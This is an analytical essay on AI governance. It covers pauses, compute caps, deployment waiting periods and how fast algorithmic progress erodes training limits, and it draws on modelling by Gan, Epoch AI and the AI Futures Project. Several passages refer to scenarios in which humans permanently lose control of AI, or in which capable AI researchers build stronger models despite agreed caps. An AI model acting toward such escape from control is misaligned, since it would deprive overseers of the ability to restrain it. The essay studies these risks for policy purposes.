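Time gained by a pause is worth more at some levels of AI capability than at others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the term "critical window" for the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when preparation achieves the most. By then, misalignment researchers would have models close enough to the dangerous ones to experiment on, and those models could do some of the research. For unemployment, the window might open when the first workers lose their jobs to AI, because governments could then most easily pass new forms of support.

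A short pause that ends before the critical window opens does not increase the time developers spend in it. It may shorten that time if developers are still catching up when they enter the window. Suppose capability is now at level 3 and rises one level a year, and the critical window runs from level 4 to level 5. The table shows how long developers would spend in the window under different policies. In the last column, progress after a pause runs at one and a half times its old rate until capability returns to the old curve.

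| Policy | Months in the window if progress resumes at the old rate | Months in the window with catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 12 |
| Six-month pause now, at level 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Six-month pause on reaching level 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Half-speed progress from level 4 to level 5 | 24 | 24 |

The early pause gains six months at level 3, where the time is less useful, and loses two months in the window. If the window were further off, developers would finish catching up before they reached it, and no time would be lost there. Even with catch-up, a pause at level 4 still gains two months, instead of six. A speed limit that lasts through the window works best, because any catch-up happens after developers leave it.

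Nobody knows where the window is. It would have no clear boundaries, and people might not recognise it even while they were in it. The essay therefore argues for limits that an agency can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives, such as a cap on training compute that rises at an adjustable rate, rather than a complete pause. It argues that a complete pause could still be justified in some conditions, such as when danger appears abruptly with no warning signs, or when preparation needs more time than any slowdown could provide.

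Staying in the window gives spies more time to steal a nearly dangerous model and criminals more time to misuse it. Meanwhile the overhang keeps growing, so more organisations can afford to reach the ceiling and each would gain more by going past it.

### When catching up quickly adds danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) complicates the assumption, made in the argument about critical windows, that fast progress through dangerous levels is worse than slow progress. Its economic model follows a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, from the first AI that can do all software engineering to the first that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures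 Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%. The company's compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, and also as the AI models improve.

In the model, the danger in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model and v is the speed at which capability is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it adds up while that model remains the best. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion.

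Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing, and that the company stops capability research for 12 months at the start. Its compute quadruples during the pause, so when it resumes, research goes twice as fast as it otherwise would have at that stage. The final milestone arrives only 5.2 months late, so the company recovers more than half of the lost time. This puts Gan's model between the two extremes.

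This catch-up reduces the risk. The year of waiting adds little danger, because the first model is fairly safe. Afterwards, the company moves through the dangerous levels faster, spending less time with each dangerous model in use. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company then spends the year with a model that is already dangerous. If compute did not grow during the pause, there would be no catch-up, so a pause in which nobody learned anything could only add danger.

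This result, which seems to contradict the argument from overhang, depends on how danger varies with speed. In Gan's model, the danger of each month's steps is proportional to v, the speed of progress. If the speed doubles, each month is twice as dangerous but the company needs half as many months, so the total danger stays the same. If danger grew with the square of speed, each month would be four times as dangerous, so the total would double even with half as many months.

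In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) set out this condition for technology in general. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that doing risky experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, but that faster growth adds risk if the danger is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that each further increase in speed adds more danger than the last. Slow progress also adds risk, because the danger from existing technology lasts longer. They therefore find that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

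In Gan's model, the steps have to become much more dangerous before a pause backfires, because the company also spends less time at each dangerous level. If danger from the steps rose with the square of speed, and nothing changed at full speed, the pause would cause a rise of about 2.7 points instead of a fall of 4.7. The two effects balance when danger rises with speed to the power of roughly 1.65.

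There are good reasons to expect danger to rise more than in proportion to the speed of progress. Belrose worries that sudden jumps leave too little time for corrections and no trusted model of similar strength, and both problems get worse together as progress speeds up. But nobody has measured how quickly the danger grows, so we don't know whether it grows fast enough for a pause to backfire.

The company's work during the pause matters much more than how fast it catches up. If it moves its research compute to safety work for the 12 months and then keeps to its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Keeping to that pace takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its compute has grown in the meantime. In a similar case, where the pause starts six weeks later and the company returns to full-speed research, the chance is 20%. Safety research therefore accounts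 for most of the reduction, and preventing catch-up adds only a few percentage points. These results rely on the assumption that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan derived that figure from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the productivity of safety research is the main unknown in the paper.

### The pauses of 2023 and 2026

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have covered only models more capable than GPT-4. None of the leading developers adopted it, so it produced no evidence about catch-up. The timing was poor when judged by critical windows, because researchers would have spent the pause studying models far less capable than those of 2026.

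In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

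Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the estimate is right, the company recovers about 95% of the lost time.

The figure is low mainly because the modeled restriction delays one training run while the rest of R&D continues. Researchers keep running experiments, improving their methods and refining already pretrained models, with help from the best existing model. When the postponed run finally starts, it uses January's methods instead of November's, which makes up for much of the delay. The only loss is that researchers spend a few weeks with a somewhat weaker assistant than they would otherwise have had.

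Gan's equations show how much this assumption matters. If a company stopped all capability research for the first six weeks of the 18 months, it would reach the final milestone about 15 days late. The delay is much shorter than the pause because compute keeps growing, but it is at least five times the delay from postponing pretraining alone. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

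Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time when the question is how soon a rival's model will overtake Anthropic's current one, but short when the question is how soon somebody will build a dangerous model. Lifland's estimate also implies that Anthropic lost very little of its long-term position because of the delay, which should make such delays easier for companies to accept and less useful to everyone else.

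The estimate covers only the later start. Rojas reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work that included alignment. That leaves fewer people for capability research, so it probably slows progress in a way that a later start does not. But a commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its compute refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn.

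None of this is direct evidence of how quickly capability catches up, because Anthropic's postponed run has not begun. The argument that capability would catch up almost completely after a short delay is so far based on models and on the fact that research continues during the delay.

### Limits on research compute

If research lets developers catch up, a government or an industry agreement could limit research directly. A recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, illustrates what happens if research is not limited. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would train no model that predicts better than the limit until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. This proposal caps training by capability, and that kind of cap leaves the most potential progress in reserve.

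Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but expect it to leave a large algorithmic overhang, because companies would still have a reason to look for better methods and would store them up without using them. Spies could steal these methods, or a company could abandon the agreement and return to "something close to the original capabilities trend". They also find it plausible that a company could refine existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human researchers, and that this AI could then build stronger models despite the limit. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods.

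*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes slowing that search by capping how much compute each company may use for R&D in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a steeply rising tax on this compute, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. The paper also proposes a cap on individual training runs, because a company could otherwise put its whole allowance into one enormous run. A company could earn a higher R&D cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely.

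A cap on training compute suits dangers that appear suddenly above some level, such as loss of control, because it limits the amount of compute directly. A tax suits harms that grow smoothly, such as the strain on a society that has to adapt quickly, and it still allows the most valuable training runs. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will pay the tax on more compute, so less overhang will build up, but the tax will slow development less unless the government raises the rate.

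Limits on R&D are harder to police than a cap on training runs, because a company could spread its R&D over thousands of small jobs and label some of them as customer service. It could also split itself into several companies. Companies would still learn from each other's published research, and a cap that affects only the leaders would let followers close the gap. The essay still favours these limits over restrictions on data centres or chip factories, which it rejects because they would hit useful and fairly safe AI as hard as dangerous AI.

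Larsen and Dean propose a similar limit, expressed as a share of each company's compute. Companies would log every job, sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Work that makes models both safer and more capable would count toward the limit. In the proposal's example, the share going to capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps earning from its chips because it uses more of them to serve customers. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

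Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems improving AI. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its old level in just under 13 months. The company makes some progress in the meantime, so the delay is somewhat shorter. In Gan's equations, the final milestone comes about nine months late. The AI Futures Project thinks compute matters more than Gan assumes. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the group's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence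 explosion about five times as fast. With that figure, the delay is between ten and eleven months.

Another option is to make companies wait before they use a new model for their own research. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days. The wait would apply to each new model, so the delays add up. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland's figures for a slightly earlier milestone are similar.

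| Measure | Milestone delayed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model assists research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait before each new model assists research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

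All four estimates come from the same group, so they share its assumptions, and the milestones are not identical. But the differences are large, and they correspond to how much of the research each measure affects. A much longer wait might be about as effective as the cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge compute caps to be about as good as such waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later.

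These measures also leave a company with resources in reserve. Under a waiting rule, it has finished models that it may not yet use for research. Under a compute cap, it has chips that it can move back to capabilities R&D on the day the cap ends. It could then put 4.3 times as much compute into a training run, and its research would go two to three times as fast, but it would still have to make the discoveries it had missed under the cap. After a cap on training alone, the company would already have those discoveries and could use them in its first large run. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang gives the same reason for delaying the use of new models while letting their training continue.

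A cap set as a percentage also becomes less restrictive as the stock of chips grows. If a company's stock doubles every six months, then after 13 months 15% of its chips can do as much research as 64% could at the start. If chip production had stopped before the cap began, the company's research compute would stay at about a quarter of its old level for as long as the cap lasted.

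## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

A training cap set at a fixed number of operations also becomes less restrictive over time, regardless of the stock of chips, because better methods get more capability out of each operation. Nobody knows how quickly this happens. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Compounded over five years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about three million. The estimates vary partly because of statistical noise and partly because researchers have measured different things.

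### Fitting a curve to past models

The usual starting point is a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The researchers fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's performance to its size, training data and date. They attributed any improvement that size and data could not explain to better methods. The pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which most people round to 3. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the yearly reduction with updated data, and it now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

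The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this assumption clearly false and describes an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that progress could have been as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

Researchers also struggle to find a test that works for long enough. Weak models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and strong ones all score close to 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

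capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only compute varied. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each, and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about 6 times. So the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling about 6-fold a year.

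This figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models imply 4-fold progress and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the full range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models at once lowered the rate for the most capable models to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because larger models also tend to be newer, so the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

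### Matching an earlier model with less compute

A more direct approach is to choose a level of capability and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it changes over time. Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping bands of capability. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the researchers trusted these results less than their main estimate.

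The method can be badly wrong when the first model to reach a level of performance used much more compute than it needed. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. The gap arose because the two companies used different amounts of compute, not because algorithms improved 5-fold that month. Treating it as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

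Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the same approach to models from 2023 to 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks. The median reduction in compute across capability levels was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure in the title is an average weighted by Scher's judgment, and estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, accounted for the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

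Scher uses "catch-up" to mean the decline in the compute needed to match an existing model. Matching a model is easier than building a better one because developers know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Better methods may improve the best models at quite a different rate, which Scher did not try to measure.

### Tracking the price of a fixed score

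Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, but they do publish prices, so a third method tracks the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) measured this price on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later.

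Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. On two coding benchmarks, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a fall equivalent to 64-fold a year. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at a rate of 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms.

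The 13-fold figure should not be used to predict how fast a training cap erodes, because it measures the price customers pay to run a finished model, while a cap limits the operations used to train one. The price depends on chip costs, the model's size, the length of its answers and the seller's margin. It can fall even as training compute rises. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than would otherwise be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold.

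The reverse happened with two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But according to Scher, the newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate how much better algorithms lower the price of using AI. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins thin, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. This gave an estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithms.

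*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result alongside Epoch AI's 8-month halving time and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of a 4-fold improvement a year. All three imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of running models, while Epoch AI measured the efficiency of training them.

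### Gains from data and from longer reasoning

Much of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), based partly on how much the leading companies spend on data. The data-labeling firms Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models.

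Distillation shows how large these gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of that model's compute to train. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model. Most estimates count only the final training run, so a saving that depends on someone else's large model looks like a better algorithm.

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. This figure is too narrow for a training cap, because a developer under the cap can use better data as well as better algorithms. It matters more for a research restriction, because a law that covers only algorithms, not data, may miss most of the progress it was meant to stop.

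Reasoning at run time also distorts the comparison. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so part of their apparent saving in training compute came from using more compute on each answer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about 10-fold in apparent training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The 2024 study does not include this gain because it covered only pretraining and ended in 2023. Price data are a better measure for reasoning models if researchers count the cost of the whole answer rather than the price per word.

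Newer models may also do well on benchmarks because their developers prepared them for those tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress, counting data and all stages of training, reduces the compute needed 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho is uneasy about this estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 uses compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although the two do not look very different in design. A simpler comparison suggests a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge.

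### The erosion of a fixed cap

If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years. The last column of the table converts the five-year figure into a number of chips, again assuming that 100,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days.

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After five years | H100s needed for a 33-day run after five years |
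|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 9,500 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ | 410 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 1 |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²² | 10¹⁷ | 1, for six minutes |

The bottom row is implausible as a forecast, which shows that a rate seen over two years, at a few levels of capability, can't simply be extended to five. The 10-fold row is also hard to believe by year five, when it would let one chip reproduce today's best models in a month. But either rate could hold for one or two years, and a government would need to plan for that possibility.

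Which estimated rate to use depends on what the government is worried about. If it fears that more organisations will build something as capable as today's best models, the higher estimates are more relevant, because those organisations can learn from the existing models. If it fears that a leading company will train something much stronger without exceeding the cap, the lower estimates are probably a better guide, because distillation helps a developer match an existing model but helps much less in surpassing it.

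To hold capability steady, a government would have to lower the cap each year by the same factor that methods improve, which would bring more, and smaller, clusters of chips under the rule. It could instead set the first cap below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose officials believe that danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and they set the cap at 10²⁵. This tenfold margin lasts almost five years if methods improve 1.6-fold a year, just over two years at 3-fold, one year at 10-fold and less than seven months at 60-fold. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That follows if the high estimates are right or if the cap has little margin. At 3-fold, a tenfold margin would give governments about two years to agree on research limits.

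### A hardware halt with research left free

A halt on chip production alone has the same weakness, because better methods make each existing chip more useful. The faster algorithms improve, the less the halt slows progress. Installed capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year without a halt and 3-fold with one, so a year's worth of progress takes 25 months under the halt. It takes 18 months if methods improve 10-fold a year, and three and a half years if they improve 1.6-fold.

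If a government restricts chips first, the rate of algorithmic progress also affects how soon it has to restrict research. Over a two-year gap, effective compute grows 2.6-fold at the lowest of these rates, 9-fold at a rate of 3-fold a year and 100-fold at 10-fold a year. A government that believes the low estimate has time to negotiate over research after it has stopped the chips, but one that believes Ho's best guess has to restrict research almost immediately.

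The speed of algorithmic progress matters more if AI systems do the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It did in 49% of all simulations, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model includes the compute that runs the AI researchers, but not the compute they would need for experiments and training runs.

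All these calculations assume that methods would keep improving at their past rates after chip production stopped. But every estimate of those rates comes from a period when developers had more chips each year to test ideas on, larger models to produce training data, and far more staff. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. If a halt slowed research, the cap would erode more slowly than the table shows.

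## How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

If a halt to chip production also slowed the search for better methods, it would hold back AI for much longer than past rates of progress suggest. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips would become 243 times more productive in five years. If researchers can't keep up that pace without new chips, the gain could be closer to tenfold.

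Algorithmic progress depends on compute in two ways. First, researchers need chips to test which ideas work. Second, some methods save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, so developers get the full benefit only as their runs grow. If the supply of new chips halted, researchers could still experiment on the chips they already have, but the largest possible training run would soon stop growing.

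### The compute behind past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model trained for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

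Many of the methods took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 network design that almost all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in about 32 hours. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

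Barnett then looked at which methods researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s per research group. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A hardware halt is far milder than either cap, because the leading companies would keep all their chips, which would have been enough to develop every method on the list.

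However, new methods are taking more compute to develop. Among methods that needed more than a trivial amount, the number of operations used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median method will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and 10²⁶ by about 2033, enough to occupy 100,000 H100s for a month. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then run 2.5 times fewer such projects each year than the year before. But Barnett's data can't show whether researchers need larger experiments or run them because they have more chips.

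The estimates also understate how much compute the research used. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and many leave out later tests of a method in a large run. Barnett could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would probably run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute.

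### Replacing chips with researchers

A company that can't get more chips could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to choose its experiments more carefully. How much this helps depends on how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard economic formula, called a production function:

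R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the amount of effective research, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, determines how far labour can replace compute. When σ is 0, compute and labour work like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. When σ is 1 or above, there is no such limit.

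The table shows how much research would increase if a company added labour but no chips, with γ set at 0.5 for illustration.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 3.7-fold | 5-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | No ceiling |

The 0.7 figure is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but uses the manufacturing figure as a reason to expect a similar bottleneck there.

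Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate was 2.58. A value that high would make labour a good substitute for chips.

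The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the leading models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, the useful input is the number of such tests a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used in its largest training runs. These tests have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

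Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on press reports of OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Epoch AI's analysis of the same spending implies that most of the "training" compute did not go into final runs either. The fixed ratio also keeps the number of full-scale tests constant in the data, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make their second estimate badly wrong.

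Even if the second estimate is right, research could continue during a halt. The supply of chips and the size of training runs would both stop growing, so a company could keep running as many full-scale tests as before. Existing researchers could continue their work, but hiring more would add almost nothing.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues also call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a much larger run. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and further research could improve those predictions.

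The value of σ might also change as research grows. In a forum reply about the study, Whitfill suggested that it could fall over time, in which case AI researchers would speed up progress for a while before a shortage of chips stopped the acceleration. A single low value may not fit the past, either. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, extra compute could raise research at most fivefold unless the staff grew too. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold and labour only a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold, yet there is no sign that the extra compute stopped helping.

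### Methods that work better in larger runs

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose efficiency gain grows with the compute used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that such methods account for most of the progress in pretraining. They set out to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

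Researchers first trained small models with and without particular improvements, and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for other methods still left the total below 100-fold, so most of the 22,000-fold gain did not appear in small runs.

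The researchers next compared how the Transformer and the LSTM, which was common before it and reads text one piece at a time, improved with size. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, and subtracted 1.9 for the part that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is training compute. Because the Transformer improves faster, its advantage in compute efficiency roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. This advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and the researchers extrapolated that it would reach 352-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

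The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more data. Under DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase both tenfold. The two rules perform about equally well in some smaller runs, but by 2023 the newer one was reducing the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

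Including the smaller improvements, the total efficiency gain is 3,360-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together might give a 20-fold gain.

In these results, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. One example is a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63% a year simply because the runs get larger. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. A rate measured against an old design therefore includes gains that would stop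 when training runs stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new methods.

The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain because it comes from extending the experimental trends across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the same two innovations still explain most of the progress. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, which could exaggerate the difference.

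Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in model design with changes in data. On a simple reading of its results, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If that is right, the Transformer's growing advantage accounts for only part of recent progress. Gains from better data may also change with compute differently from gains from better model design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but became less useful as compute increased.

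The same notes give reasons to think that other important methods are scale-dependent. Two studies found that the advantage of mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues had treated as fixed, grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to train reasoning models, probably works poorly on small models because they succeed too rarely to learn from their successes. Forethought says there is no conclusive evidence on this.

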